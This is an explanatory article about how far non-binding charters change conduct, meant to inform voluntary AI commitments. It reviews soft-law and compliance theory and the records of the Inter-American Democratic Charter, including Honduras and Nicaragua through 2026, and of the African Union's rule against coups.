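# Can non-binding regional charters shape AI behavior? Evidence from compliance records

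## What non-binding charters are and how compliance is measured

A regional charter is a text of shared principles that the members of a regional body, such as the Organization of American States or the African Union, adopt together. Some charters are treaties. Others, such as the Inter-American Democratic Charter of 2001, have no treaty status, or lawyers disagree about their legal force. International lawyers class these as soft law, meaning written commitments between states or companies that no court or authority can legally enforce.

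Most international texts on AI are non-binding too, and few are old enough to judge. The voluntary commitments that leading AI developers made to the White House date only from 2023. Regional bodies have had similar texts for decades, through coups, elections and changes of government, so there is a record of what signatories did once a promise became inconvenient. That record is relevant to whether voluntary texts can shape AI behavior, meaning what governments and developers do with AI. Such texts can affect a model's own outputs only indirectly, by changing how developers train, test or release the model.

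### Why states and companies choose soft law

Scholars define soft law in two ways. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) stays close to lawyers' usage, in which a soft-law text does not bind but either helps to interpret rules that do or contains promises that create expectations about future conduct. Those expectations distinguish a charter from a campaign speech, although Guzman and Meyer accept that soft law shades gradually into ordinary politics. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal use a broader definition, which Shaffer and Pollack (2010) adopt in *Hard vs. Soft Law*. Under this definition, a text is harder or softer depending on how far it obliges the parties, how precise it is, and whether the parties delegate its interpretation to someone else. A binding treaty with vague language and no tribunal would then count as soft. The narrower definition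 is more common and simpler to apply, but precision and delegation remain useful because two non-binding charters can differ greatly in both.

States bargain hard and long over binding duties, and a treaty may then have to pass a national parliament. According to Shaffer and Pollack, defenders of soft law argue that it is easier to negotiate, intrudes less on sovereignty in sensitive areas, leaves room to learn, and is open to companies, agencies and campaign groups as well as states.

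Even so, Guzman and Meyer find it odd that states routinely negotiate important agreements and then declare them unenforceable, which large firms would rarely do after months of negotiating a contract. Part of their explanation is that penalties between states destroy value. Damages for a broken contract go to the injured firm, but a state that breaks a treaty loses reputation or suffers retaliation, and the injured state gains no equivalent benefit. In an invented example, any breach destroys 20 units of joint benefit. Under a treaty, one promise in ten fails and each resulting quarrel destroys another 50, so the expected loss per promise is 0.1 × (20 + 50) = 7. Under a voluntary text, two promises in ten fail but each quarrel destroys only 10, so the expected loss is 0.2 × (20 + 10) = 6. The parties are therefore slightly better off with the voluntary text, even though they break it twice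 as often.

Guzman and Meyer argue that when states are unsure whether today's rule will suit later circumstances, they may also want a rule that a party can easily abandon, in the hope that the others will follow it to a better one. But a party that merely wants to cheat can abandon the rule just as easily.

In a three-year comparative study for the American Society of International Law, the international lawyer Dinah Shelton found several motives for choosing non-binding texts. *Commitment and Compliance* (de Jonge Oudraat and Simmons, 1999) records a talk in which she summarised the first findings. Governments valued speed and flexibility in arms control and the environment, where technology keeps changing. Companies used voluntary codes, such as the Sullivan Principles for companies active in South Africa under apartheid, because they cannot write treaties. Shelton added that such codes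 also give companies a way to pre-empt binding regulation, a motive to consider wherever an industry drafts its own commitments. Most of the texts in the study supplemented a treaty or prepared the way for one, which makes it hard to say how much of any good conduct the non-binding text itself produced.

### Compliance, effect and depth

Compliance means that a signatory's conduct matches what it promised, whatever the reason. The effect of a commitment is the part of that conduct that would have been different without it. To infer effect from compliance, an observer needs a baseline, which is what the signatory would probably have done anyway. The depth of a commitment is how far the signatory would have to move from that baseline to comply.

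Suppose ten states adopt a charter promising something that nine of them already do. Compliance is 90 percent on the day of signing. If the tenth state never changes, compliance stays at 90 percent and the charter has had no effect. If the tenth state starts complying because of the charter, the charter has still changed the conduct of only one signatory. The table compares this hypothetical charter with two more demanding ones, also hypothetical.

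| | States doing it at signing | States doing it five years later | States that would have done it by then anyway | Compliance | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 90% | none |
| Charter B | 2 | 5 | 2 | 50% | 3 states |
| Charter C | 2 | 5 | 5 | 50% | none |

Charters B and C have identical records. They differ only in the column that nobody can observe.

Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, gives international whaling as a real example of the first kind. For most of the regime's history, governments set the total catch at roughly what the industry wanted to take, so compliance was close to perfect and conduct hardly changed. Charter C resembles the case of the former Soviet states, which met many environmental commitments after 1991 because their economies had collapsed and their factories had stopped polluting.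 Raustiala's example of poor compliance with real effect, as in charter B, comes from American domestic law. Los Angeles has struggled for decades to meet the limits of the Clean Air Act, but the number of days on which it broke the ozone limit fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated 60 or fewer in 1999. Other causes may have contributed, but few people would credit them with the whole improvement.

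*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) used this distinction to challenge a body of research on compliance. Scholars had found that states mostly keep their agreements even though violators go unpunished, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. The paper compares this reasoning to that of a school board member who wants to cut music budgets. She counts the wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, finds equally few in both, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose the agreements they sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. High compliance may therefore mean only that they chose agreements that were easy to keep.

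In a simple model, two countries charge each other tariffs of 100 percent and agree to equal cuts. Each would gain for a while by cheating, and the only deterrent is that the other would return to high tariffs for some time. As the cuts deepen, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the deal. In this example, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent. Weak penalties can therefore support only shallow agreements, at least where each party would rather cheat while the others comply.

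Downs and colleagues offer evidence that fits this, though they acknowledge gaps in it. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze land-based missile launchers at existing numbers. States made most of their cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals before they had ratified the Montreal Protocol, which required those cuts. As commitments deepened in trade and European integration, governments also strengthened enforcement. The large arms cuts at the end of the Cold War look like an exception because they were deep but lacked strong penalties. However, the Soviet Union was collapsing, and no one can say what it would have done otherwise.

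The opposing, "managerial" view is that most states mean to keep their word. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, treat this as a working assumption because they think nobody can verify the general level of compliance. They give three reasons for it. Officials save effort by following a settled rule instead of weighing the pros and cons each time. Negotiation fits the agreement to the signatories' interests, and to some extent changes how they see those interests. And states feel bound by law. When states do fall short, the usual causes are ambiguous wording, lack of money or administrative capacity, and the time that social and economic change takes. The remedies are therefore clearer texts, assistance and transparency. Chayes and Chayes allow for exceptions, notably human rights agreements that a state signs to please an audience at home or abroad with little intention of carrying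 them out.

Chayes and Chayes's argument concerns treaties, and it weakens when applied to charters. The sense of legal obligation disappears or shrinks to something more like embarrassment. Habit and negotiated interest remain, but these would also make a promise shallow. The two sides still predict different things. If Chayes and Chayes are right, breaches should cluster where the wording is unclear or the state is poor, and should decline when states get help. If Downs and colleagues are right, breaches should cluster where keeping the promise is burdensome, and clarifying the wording will do little to reduce them.

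Raustiala points out that a government worried about its compliance record will water down a treaty, but may accept an ambitious target if it is not binding. States around the North Sea adopted non-binding pollution cuts far more demanding than their binding ones. A group of European states made a non-binding promise to reduce nitrogen oxide emissions by 30 percent when the binding protocol required only a freeze, and detailed case studies suggest that they cut more than they otherwise would have. Raustiala calls the evidence suggestive and notes that it depends heavily on guesses about what emissions would have been without the promise. Still, it means that soft law can set ambitious targets, and 50 percent compliance with such a target may be a better result than full compliance with a weak treaty.

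### How a voluntary text can change conduct

If no court enforces a charter, any influence it has must come from some other mechanism. There are five main candidates, and each would leave different evidence.

Reputation is the usual explanation for why states comply with charters that do not bind them. Downs and Jones describe it as central to the dominant theory of how states cooperate without a central authority. When a signatory breaks its word, other parties become warier of making agreements with it. Guzman and Meyer expect breaking a voluntary text to damage a state's reputation less than breaking a treaty, which is part of the reason states choose voluntary texts. If reputation affects compliance, signatories should correct breaches after others publicly name them, and should comply less when nobody is watching. If a government ignores repeated condemnation and goes on signing agreements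 as before, that is evidence that the damage to its reputation was small.

A text can also work by giving everyone a common standard. Many parties may not much care which rule they follow as long as the others follow it too, as with a format for reporting accidents. Once the text sets the rule, nobody gains by departing from it. Practice should then converge soon after adoption, without any monitoring, and outsiders may copy the standard. Guzman and Meyer regard coordination as the least significant of their reasons for soft law, and it helps little with promises that require signatories to give up money or power.

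Domestic courts and campaigners can use a text that foreign governments would never enforce. A court may interpret a binding law in light of a non-binding one, as Shaffer and Pollack note, and campaigners may judge their own government by a target in the text. Raustiala describes this happening in Britain under the European agreement on acid rain. Britain suffered little local damage, but domestic groups and foreign critics judged its policy against the agreement's emission targets. The agreement was a treaty, though its rules worked more by persuasion than by legal force. Evidence of this mechanism in a compliance record would include judgments, parliamentary debates and campaigns that cite the text, followed by a change of policy. The mechanism depends on governments responding to domestic pressure, so it would probably fail in closed political systems.

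Losing money or market access can serve as the penalty that a charter's text lacks. The committee that handles breaches of the Montreal Protocol had no direct power over the states concerned. Then the Global Environment Facility, a separate fund, withheld money for new ozone projects in Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine until the committee had approved their compliance plans. By 1998 all five were moving toward full compliance. This commitment was also a treaty, but the treaty did not create the link to funding, and an outside body could attach money to a voluntary code in the same way. Where such a condition drives compliance, conduct changes when the condition takes effect, perhaps years after signature, and slips back if the payments end. Most of the credit then belongs to the money, although the funder took its requirements from the text.

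The last route is hardening, in which a voluntary commitment becomes a legal duty. The North Sea states later wrote some of their voluntary cuts into binding rules. A law that repeats the wording or thresholds of an earlier charter is good evidence that the charter influenced the drafters, but weaker evidence that the law would not have come without it. Voluntary commitments can also work against binding law. Companies may sign a code to prevent legislation, and Shaffer and Pollack show that states sometimes promote soft law to undermine existing hard law. Years of voluntary commitments alongside a stalled bill would fit this pattern.

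### The questions for each record

A compliance record for any charter or code must first establish what the signatories promised and how precisely. In *Commitment and Compliance*, Shelton (2000) names the type of obligation and its specificity among the factors likely to affect compliance. In her initial findings, states complied well with the clearly worded UN resolutions on driftnet fishing and relatively poorly with the vague Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They also found it easier to refrain from something than to take action. Precision matters for measurement too, because when a promise is vague, a quiet breach looks the same as an honest difference of interpretation.

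Shelton found that monitoring, the regular checking of conduct against a commitment, was crucial to compliance, and Raustiala finds that non-binding commitments appear to work best alongside regular review. Signatories may report on themselves, be checked by an independent body, or undergo peer review by other members and the panels they appoint. Self-reporting is the cheapest method and the easiest to abuse. The nearly perfect whaling record rested partly on Soviet catch figures that, according to later evidence, the Soviet Union had systematically falsified. Shelton's cases also suggest that states are easier to regulate than companies and other private actors, which is a reason for caution about applying the experience of governments to AI developers.

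The consequences of a breach are separate from the chance of detection. Guzman (2003) treats treaty form, compulsory dispute settlement and monitoring as tools that states can choose from to make those consequences more severe. A non-binding charter lacks treaty form and usually lacks compulsory dispute settlement. A breach may then lead to suspension from a regional body, lost funds, bad publicity or nothing at all, and the consequences are weaker still if the signatory can simply leave. Compliance records should therefore include exit, meaning withdrawal from a commitment or from the body that oversees it, as well as breaches.

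Records of what signatories did have to cover the whole period, because compliance changes over time and a snapshot can mislead, as the post-Soviet pollution figures show. By 1999, Shelton saw compliance declining under the Helsinki Accords, the 1975 East–West declaration on security and human rights, and improving under the human rights texts of the Organization of American States.

The hardest question is what signatories would have done without the charter, and every answer is an estimate. Downs and colleagues suggest using either the situation at the time of signing or the trend in the years before as a baseline, and call both crude. Comparing signatories with similar states or companies that did not sign helps, unless those that signed were already more inclined to behave well. Occasionally a rule is removed, and the change in behavior shows its effect. Raustiala reports that when Montana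 replaced its daytime speed limit with a requirement to drive reasonably, most residents drove much as before, but the share of motorists above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 percent. Researchers can make a similar comparison when a government leaves a charter or a company drops a pledge. Otherwise, they have to estimate the effect from the timing of decisions and the reasons decision-makers gave, and the estimate is seldom precise enough to state as a percentage.

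## The Inter-American Democratic Charter, 2001 to 2026

The 34 active members of the Organization of American States (OAS), every country in the Americas except Cuba, adopted the Inter-American Democratic Charter in Lima on 11 September 2001. Its first article says the region's peoples have a right to democracy, which their governments must promote and defend. The region has since gone through several coups, many disputed elections and the gradual dismantling of democracy in Nicaragua, so the Charter has a long record of breaches and of responses to them.

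### Adoption and legal force

Peru proposed the Charter after President Alberto Fujimori resigned in 2000. Fujimori had been elected, but in 1992 he closed Congress and purged the courts. Peru wanted the OAS to be able to act against elected governments that eroded democratic institutions, as well as against soldiers who overthrew elected governments (Palestini, *Why is the collective protection of democracy in the Americas doomed*, 2021). The United States and Canada supported the idea, but some Latin American states resisted it because they feared interference in their affairs.

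The General Assembly, the highest political body of the OAS, failed to approve a text of the charter in June 2001, and a working group went through more than a dozen drafts that August. Rudy (2006), in *A Quick Look at the Inter-American Democratic Charter of the OAS*, recounts disputes over the title and over whether the text could mention human rights treaties that some members had not ratified. On September 11, news of the attacks in New York and Washington led the ministers to vote quickly.

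The OAS General Assembly adopted the Charter as a resolution, so no parliament had to ratify it. Rudy, a former lawyer in the OAS legal department, considers it arguably more a political document than a legal one, because its success depends on the will of governments. The drafters still tried to give it a legal basis. The founding treaty of the OAS, signed in 1948, already had an article that allowed members to suspend a government that had taken power by force. The delegates asked the Inter-American Juridical Committee, a panel of elected jurists, whether they could build on that article without amending the treaty. The committee answered that they could if they adopted the new text by consensus and stated explicitly that it interpreted the treaty. They adopted it by consensus, but the preamble mentions only the "advisability of clarifying" the treaty's provisions.

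Lawyers still disagree about whether the Democratic Charter is binding. Some argue that it is because it was adopted unanimously and sets up sanctions, while others treat it as an ordinary non-binding resolution. When Rudy wrote, ten members, including Mexico, had not ratified the amendment that added the suspension article to the treaty, so the OAS would have had to rely on the Democratic Charter alone to suspend any of them.

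The Charter was shallow when it was signed in 2001, because all the active members were already democracies and it called on them to remain so. It would become demanding only when a later leader wanted to abandon democracy.

### Chapter IV, from a request for help to suspension

Chapter IV of the Charter sets out the enforcement procedure. It begins with Article 17, under which a government that believes its democratic institutions or its legitimate hold on power are at risk may ask for help from the Secretary General, who heads the OAS staff, or the Permanent Council, where each member has an ambassador.

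Under Article 18, the OAS Secretary General or the Council may initiate a visit to analyze a situation that could affect a member's democracy, but only with that government's prior consent. The Secretary General then reports to the Council, which makes a "collective assessment" and may take decisions to preserve democracy.

Article 19 sets out the principle behind the harsher measures. It bars a government from OAS bodies for as long as there is an unconstitutional "interruption" of democracy or an unconstitutional "alteration" of the system of government that seriously harms democracy.

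Under Article 20, any member state or the Secretary General may call an immediate meeting of the Permanent Council, without the consent of the government concerned, to assess an alleged unconstitutional alteration of the constitutional regime. The Council may then try diplomacy, including mediation. If this fails, or if the matter is urgent, the Council must call a special session of the General Assembly.

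Under Article 21, a special session can suspend a member state if it finds that there has been an unconstitutional interruption of the democratic order and that diplomacy has failed. Two thirds of the member states (23 of 34) must vote in favor. The suspended state loses its seat in OAS bodies but keeps its obligations, and diplomacy continues. Article 22 requires another two-thirds vote to lift the suspension.

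Article 20 of the Charter concerns an "alteration" of the constitutional regime, while Article 21 concerns an "interruption" of the democratic order. A president who takes over the courts and the electoral commission one law at a time has plausibly altered the regime without interrupting the democratic order. The Council can assess such a case and send mediators, but the suspension clause in Article 21 does not clearly cover it.

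The Charter also lacks regular monitoring, which Shelton found crucial to compliance with non-binding texts. The Charter is on the General Assembly's permanent agenda, but only so that members "that deem it appropriate" can report on their own progress. OAS election observers come at the invitation of the government holding the election. No body above the member states decides whether a breach has occurred, and Palestini and Martinelli (2023) point out in *Enforcing peoples' right to democracy* that the Inter-American Commission and Court of Human Rights have no part in enforcement. Ambassadors make the decision on behalf of their presidents, who know that other governments could one day use the same rules against them.

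### How often members have used it, and with what result

Palestini counts 38 political crises that came to the attention of the OAS between 2001 and 2021. Member states enforced the Charter in slightly more than half of them. In 16 crises (42 percent), they concluded that neither an interruption nor an alteration had occurred and took no action under the Charter.

*The Role of the Organization of American States in Promoting Democracy* (Rodriguez Olivari, 2014) lists 17 crises between 2001 and 2012 and finds that the OAS applied the Charter in only two of them, Venezuela in 2002 and Honduras in 2009. The study was written for International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy.

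The gap comes mostly from differing definitions. In both of Rodriguez Olivari's cases, opponents had removed an elected president and the OAS treated the removal as a breach. Palestini also counts milder responses, such as declarations of support for a government in trouble. Ecuador in 2005 is a borderline case, in which the government invited an OAS mission under Article 18. Rudy treats this as an invocation of the Charter, while Rodriguez Olivari lists the crisis but does not count it as an application. The lists of crises also differ. Palestini covers nine more years, and Rodriguez Olivari's 17 include Trinidad and Tobago in 2001 under two headings.

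| What counts as using the Charter | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of a member | 2001–2021 | 1 (Honduras) |
| Application in Rodriguez Olivari's sense | 2001–2012 | 2 of 17 crises |
| Any enforcement, including declarations of support | 2001–2021 | slightly more than half of 38 crises |

These figures don't measure the Charter's effect. To assess that, Palestini looks at cases where the OAS tried to reverse a breach that had already happened, for example by returning an ousted president to office. The OAS reached its stated goals in roughly three of nine attempts, and two of those three are doubtful. Hugo Chávez returned to office about two days after the 2002 coup in Venezuela, so the Charter can have had little to do with it. In Honduras in 2009, the OAS secured an election but not the ousted president's return. The third case is Bolivia in 2008, where President Evo Morales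 survived an attempt at secession. Even there, the OAS shared the work with the Union of South American Nations, a separate body with its own rules on democracy, which played an important role in the joint mission.

Nine cases are too few for a precise estimate. If they are treated as independent trials with the same chance of success, the 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, is roughly 12 to 65 percent for three successes and 2 to 43 percent for one. The procedure could therefore work more often than not or hardly ever. The real uncertainty is greater still because the cases are not a random sample. Governments chose the crises in which they would act, and they may have chosen those where success was likely or where a powerful member wanted a result.

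The nine cases also leave out deterrence, because a coup that the plotters called off does not appear in any list of crises. Rodriguez Olivari's table lists six coups and two "self-coups", in which a president seizes extra powers, from 1990 to the Charter's adoption, and four coups and no self-coups from 2001 to 2012. The decline is consistent with deterrence, but the numbers are small, and the Charter's predecessors of 1991 and 1992 were already in place for much of the earlier period. Statistical studies of democracy clauses are better suited to detecting deterrence because they pool many more countries.

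### Honduras in 2009

The 2009 coup in Honduras was about as clear a breach of the Charter as there could be. In June soldiers removed President Manuel Zelaya, and Roberto Micheletti took over. The OAS suspended Honduras within days and demanded Zelaya's return to office. Micheletti was still in power when Porfirio Lobos won the election that November. The OAS later lifted the suspension, although Zelaya had never returned to the presidency.

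The OAS can count the new elected government as a success, but the election may owe nothing to the suspension, since Honduras elects its president every four years and was due to vote in 2009 anyway. Reinstating Zelaya was the demand that went against Micheletti's interests, and Micheletti did not meet it. Thomas Legler, a professor of international relations in Mexico City, suggests one reason in Americas Quarterly's *Why a Shield for Democracy in the Americas is Under Strain*. Washington had reportedly promised not to recognize the winner of the election unless Zelaya first returned to office, and then allegedly went back on the promise. Micheletti's side could accept a few months without a seat at the OAS if the next president could deal normally with the United States.

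Honduras had another crisis eight years later, but the response was different. OAS observers found serious irregularities in the 2017 election, in which President Juan Orlando Hernández sought another term, and the Secretary General asked for a new vote. According to Palestini, the United States, Mexico and others quickly recognized Hernández as the winner, and the Permanent Council did not discuss the matter. Palestini attributes this to political affinity and to Washington's interest in cooperation on migration and drugs. The Charter was the same in both crises, but the breach had changed from a coup to electoral fraud, and the interests of the larger members had changed too.

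### Nicaragua's exit and the resolution of 2026

In 2005, Nicaragua's government sought diplomatic support from the OAS during a domestic crisis, and the General Assembly cited Article 18 of the Charter in its favor. Daniel Ortega returned to the presidency in 2007 and now governs with his wife, Rosario Murillo. After protests in 2018, in which about 300 people died according to the United Nations, the couple tightened their control over the country.

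The OAS responded with a series of resolutions. The first, in July 2018, condemned violence by police and armed groups and asked the government to set an electoral calendar, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). In June 2021, with an election due that November, the Permanent Council condemned the arrest of opposition candidates and demanded their release. Guatemala voted for the text but added a footnote, included in the version the OAS published, stating that the resolution did not open the way to Article 21. In October, 26 members voted for another resolution, which urged Nicaragua to apply the Charter's principles "without delay", according to The Tico Times' *OAS resolution calls for free elections in Nicaragua* (2021). Ortega won a fourth consecutive term the next month with seven potential rivals in prison.

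On 19 November 2021 Ortega called for Nicaragua to leave the OAS. The following month the Permanent Council found that his government had seriously undermined democracy, according to the Buenos Aires Times article *OAS finds Nicaragua in breach of the Inter-American Democratic Charter*. The Council also reminded Nicaragua that withdrawal takes two years and that its obligations remain in force until then. Members therefore had until November 2023 to suspend Nicaragua, but they did not. They only demanded, unanimously, that it release political prisoners, in 2022 and again in June 2023, according to the Nicaraguan news outlet Confidencial.

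Suspension might not have achieved much, because the Charter's heaviest penalty is the loss of a seat, and Ortega had decided to give the seat up. Guzman and Meyer expect reputation to produce much of the compliance with voluntary agreements, but five years of public condemnation did not visibly change Ortega's policy, and more of it would probably have added little. The government might still have behaved even worse without that condemnation.

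The dispute continued after Nicaragua left the OAS. On 19 July 2026 Ortega declared that the country would hold no more elections. ICTJ's *International Body Votes to Convene Emergency Meeting over Nicaragua* (2026) reports that in August the Permanent Council voted 29 to 1 to call an urgent meeting of foreign ministers, on the ground that representative democracy "no longer exists" in Nicaragua. The council relied on emergency articles of the OAS's founding treaty instead of Chapter IV of the Democratic Charter, whose final sanction cannot affect a state that has already left. On 1 September Nicaragua's National Assembly approved a constitutional reform that shuts the opposition out of elections and lengthens the presidential term to seven years.

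The foreign ministers' meeting in Washington on 2 October unanimously adopted a resolution. La Prensa's *La OEA aprueba una resolución que exige elecciones en Nicaragua* (2026) reports that it called for free elections, the unconditional release of political prisoners, the separation of powers, and the return of nationality to people the government had stripped of it. The resolution contained no sanctions, although Secretary General Albert Ramdin had asked members to consider financial and travel restrictions on officials. Only seven of the 34 member states sent their foreign ministers. The Dominican Republic announced that it would close its embassy in Nicaragua.

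The resolution also set up a group of volunteer states to seek talks with Ortega's government, meet the opposition and report back within 60 days. The OAS named the ten members a month later, on 3 November, when half of that time had passed (Villalobos, 2026, *Costa Rica y otros nueve países conformarán grupo de negociación con Nicaragua*). At that point Nicaragua had neither dropped the constitutional reform nor given it the final ratification that it still needs. The group's recommendations were due on 2 December, and an opposition movement was pressing it to propose tougher measures, according to Montero, in *Plantean a la OEA mayor presión contra el régimen de Nicaragua*.

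Nicaragua still has human rights obligations after leaving the OAS, as El Financiero's *La OEA aprueba crear un grupo de trabajo para buscar un diálogo* notes. But because it had left, the OAS could not suspend its membership and had no Nicaraguan representative to talk to on 2 October.

### Why enforcement is uneven

One common explanation is that the OAS spares its powerful members. Palestini notes that members have acted most often against Venezuela and Bolivia, with four cases each, followed by Nicaragua with three and Ecuador with two. The OAS did not invoke the Charter when Brazil's Congress removed President Dilma Rousseff through an irregular process in 2016. It also did not invoke the Charter after the January 2021 attack on the United States Capitol, which the General Secretariat condemned without mentioning the Charter. Palestini suspects that diplomats find it almost inconceivable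 to enforce the rules against large states, some of which also pay most of the OAS budget. Smaller members notice this, which somewhat weakens the rules' influence on them.

The list of targets is limited evidence of bias against small states, because most OAS members are small and would dominate the list even if enforcement were fair. Comparing similar events is more informative. Rodriguez Olivari classes the removal of Paraguay's president in 2012 as a "parliamentary coup", and by that study's count the OAS did not apply the Charter there either. Brazil may then have escaped partly because members are unwilling to judge impeachments at all. By contrast, Honduras, a small state, escaped in 2017 apparently because large states wanted it to. The cases suggest that the preferences of powerful governments matter more than the size of the country accused.

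Palestini and Martinelli examined whether an energetic Secretary General working with campaign groups could bring about enforcement of the Charter, or whether it took powerful states. They compared coups, power grabs by presidents and electoral frauds in the region between 2001 and 2020, and traced the decisions in selected cases. Cooperation between the Secretary General and campaigners was neither necessary nor sufficient. The OAS did not enforce the Charter without support from the United States, but that support was not sufficient, because Washington also needed Mexico and Brazil. Enforcement of the "right to democracy" therefore depends on the current preferences of the three countries' presidents.

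The events of 2026 offer limited support for the finding, since they are one case and the OAS was dealing with a former member. The United States led the push on Nicaragua. Mexico abstained in August and Brazil cast the only vote against calling the ministers together, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico refuses to support US-led push to address Nicaragua’s election ban*. The meeting went ahead anyway, which seems to count against the finding, but the resolution that Brazil and Mexico could accept in October had no sanctions in it. Condemnation seems to need only a majority, whereas measures that penalize the target need the support of the larger states.

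Ideological loyalty may also explain the Charter's uneven use. Legler argues in Americas Quarterly that governments of the left and right both try to shield their own side from the Charter, citing Mexico's and Brazil's reluctance over Nicaragua and the lack of any collective action over El Salvador, where President Nayib Bukele has weakened democratic institutions since 2019. Legler adds that the United States has used the Charter against left-wing opponents while overlooking the conduct of friends.

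Loyalty does not explain every vote. In 2026 Mexico cited the principle of non-intervention, which is part of its constitution, and its representative warned that calling Nicaragua's internal affairs a threat to regional security could lead to actions beyond the OAS's powers. Lopez (2021) lists Honduras among the countries that abstained when the Council condemned Nicaragua's arrests in June 2021. Its president at the time, Hernández, was a conservative with no ideological tie to Ortega, but his own election had been disputed. That fits Palestini and Martinelli's other observation, that governments hesitate to enforce norms that others could later invoke against them.

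The third explanation is the Charter's text. Governments agree more easily on what counts as a coup than on what counts as democratic erosion, which has no clear date or victim. Nine of the 17 crises Rodriguez Olivari studied were constitutional crises, the largest group, and the OAS applied the Charter to none of them. The study compares two events from 2009. Honduras quickly lost its seat after the coup, but when Venezuela's government stripped three elected opposition officials of their powers at about the same time, including the mayor of Caracas, members were unsure how to respond. Critics whom Rodriguez Olivari cites also complain that Chapter IV has no method for monitoring democracy in member states, that its key terms are vague, and that the procedure is hard to use for those who need it. A congress or court under attack from its own president cannot ask for help under Article 17,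 because only "the government" can.

The Carter Center, an American organization that observes elections, advised members to agree on what the Charter's terms mean and when they apply rather than renegotiate the text. That would help with ambiguous cases, as Chayes and Chayes's view of compliance predicts. The Charter has worked cooperatively for governments that wanted assistance, as Ecuador and Nicaragua did in 2005. But Nicaragua's case in 2026 was unambiguous, because no reading of the Charter's "periodic, free, and fair elections" is compatible with holding none. Ortega broke the promise when keeping it would have put his power at risk, as Downs and colleagues expect where penalties are weak.

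Governments have also acted outside the OAS. Palestini describes how the Union of South American Nations, created in 2008, gave its members an alternative to the OAS by adopting its own democracy protocol and election observers. In 2017 a group of Latin American countries formed the Lima Group outside the OAS to press for a change of government in Venezuela. Having several forums weakens any single text, because a government that expects an unfavorable decision from one body can turn to another.

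### Legler's defense and the request to the Inter-American Court

Writing shortly before the Charter's twenty-fifth anniversary, Legler concedes most of these criticisms but still calls it worthwhile in "modest yet meaningful ways", partly because members use it regularly. They have applied clauses of Chapter IV in support of democracy in Bolivia, Ecuador, Guatemala, Honduras, Nicaragua, Peru and Venezuela, often more than once. In July 2026 a high-level mission went to Bolivia to promote dialogue, under a resolution that alluded to the Charter. Legler also values the Charter's rules on election observation, which allow OAS missions to declare publicly that a vote was not free or fair, and its flexibility, since members can use Chapter IV both to help a threatened government and to put pressure on a would-be dictator.

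How often the Charter is used is weak evidence of its effect, since the OAS could have sent mediators to Bolivia without the Charter, as it did to Peru in 2000. The stronger argument is that the Charter has given campaigners and judges an agreed definition of democracy. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has used the Charter to interpret the political rights in the American Convention on Human Rights, a binding treaty. Soft law can matter through these domestic and judicial routes even when other governments do nothing.

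Guatemala has tried to take that route further by formally asking the Court for an advisory opinion on the right to democracy as the Charter sets it out. Human rights organizations have campaigned for the request since 2024. Legler's article mentions no ruling. A favorable opinion could lead judges to treat the promise in Article 1 as part of existing treaty obligations, which would bring it closer to a legal duty without new negotiations among member states. The Court would still have no vote in the Permanent Council, and a government that has left the OAS and ignores its resolutions might ignore the Court as well. The opinion would be more useful in countries where courts are still independent enough to apply it.

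## The African Union's rule against coups

The African Union (AU), a bloc of 55 member states, suspends governments that come to power by force. African leaders agreed on the full procedure in a non-binding declaration in 2000 and moved its contents into treaties in stages. The case therefore bears on how non-binding rules become binding, known as hardening, and on whether hardening changes conduct.

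Presidents adopted the rule, but the people it is meant to deter are mostly army officers, who did not sign it. This raises the questions of whether governments punish coups as they promised and whether officers planning a coup consider the rule.

### From the Lomé Declaration to a treaty

The AU's predecessor, the Organization of African Unity (OAU), had long put sovereignty and non-interference ahead of democracy (Singh 2022, *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*). A 1997 coup in Sierra Leone prompted OAU members to condemn unconstitutional changes of government, and in July 2000 their heads of state agreed on a common response in Lomé, Togo. The Lomé Declaration (OAU 2000) defined four such changes: a military coup against a democratically elected government, the removal of such a government by mercenaries, its removal by rebels, and an incumbent's refusal to hand over power after losing a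 free and fair election. In its *Decision on Unconstitutional Changes of Government in Africa*, the same summit chose to "restrict" the definition to those four, which suggests that governments had considered a longer list.

Under the Declaration, the OAU's chairman and Secretary-General condemn the change at once and warn the new rulers that the organization will not recognize them. The Central Organ, then the OAU's committee on conflicts, meets urgently. The new rulers have up to six months to restore constitutional order. In the meantime they lose their seat in the OAU's decision-making bodies, although the country remains a member and still owes its dues. The Secretary-General also asks other African leaders to put discreet pressure on them. If they still refuse after the deadline, the OAU imposes limited sanctions, such as visa bans or trade restrictions. A subcommittee of five states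 monitors compliance.

The Declaration mostly uses "should", and no parliament had to ratify it. It is still more precise than the enforcement chapter of the Inter-American Democratic Charter, because it sets a deadline, lists the breaches and includes a penalty that begins without a two-thirds vote.

The rule began to become binding at the same summit, where the leaders adopted the Constitutive Act, the treaty that founded the AU and prohibits unconstitutional changes of government. The AU's Peace and Security Council, made up of 15 member states, took over from the Central Organ and suspends governments under Article 30 of that treaty. In 2007 the AU adopted a second treaty, the African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance, which came into force in 2012 for the states that had ratified it.

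The African Charter made two substantive additions to the Lomé Declaration. Article 23 repeats the Declaration's four situations and adds a fifth, amending the constitution or the law in a way that violates the principles of democratic change of government. Article 25 bars those who carried out an unconstitutional change from standing in the election meant to restore democracy. The Declaration clearly shaped the Charter's wording, but the AU might have adopted a treaty without it, because the Constitutive Act already banned coups.

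### Whether democracy clauses deter coups

Regional bodies elsewhere have adopted similar rules, which researchers call democracy clauses. Wobig's 2013 doctoral dissertation, *Regional regimes for the defense of democracy and coups d'etat*, examined whether they prevent coups, as did his 2015 article in *Democratization*. He counted eight regional organizations with such a clause. To qualify, an agreement had to have treaty status and specify penalties, including possible suspension, for a member that ceased to be a democracy, so the Lomé Declaration would not qualify. However, Wobig treats the Inter-American Democratic Charter as a treaty, so his results rest partly on a text that many lawyers would call soft law.

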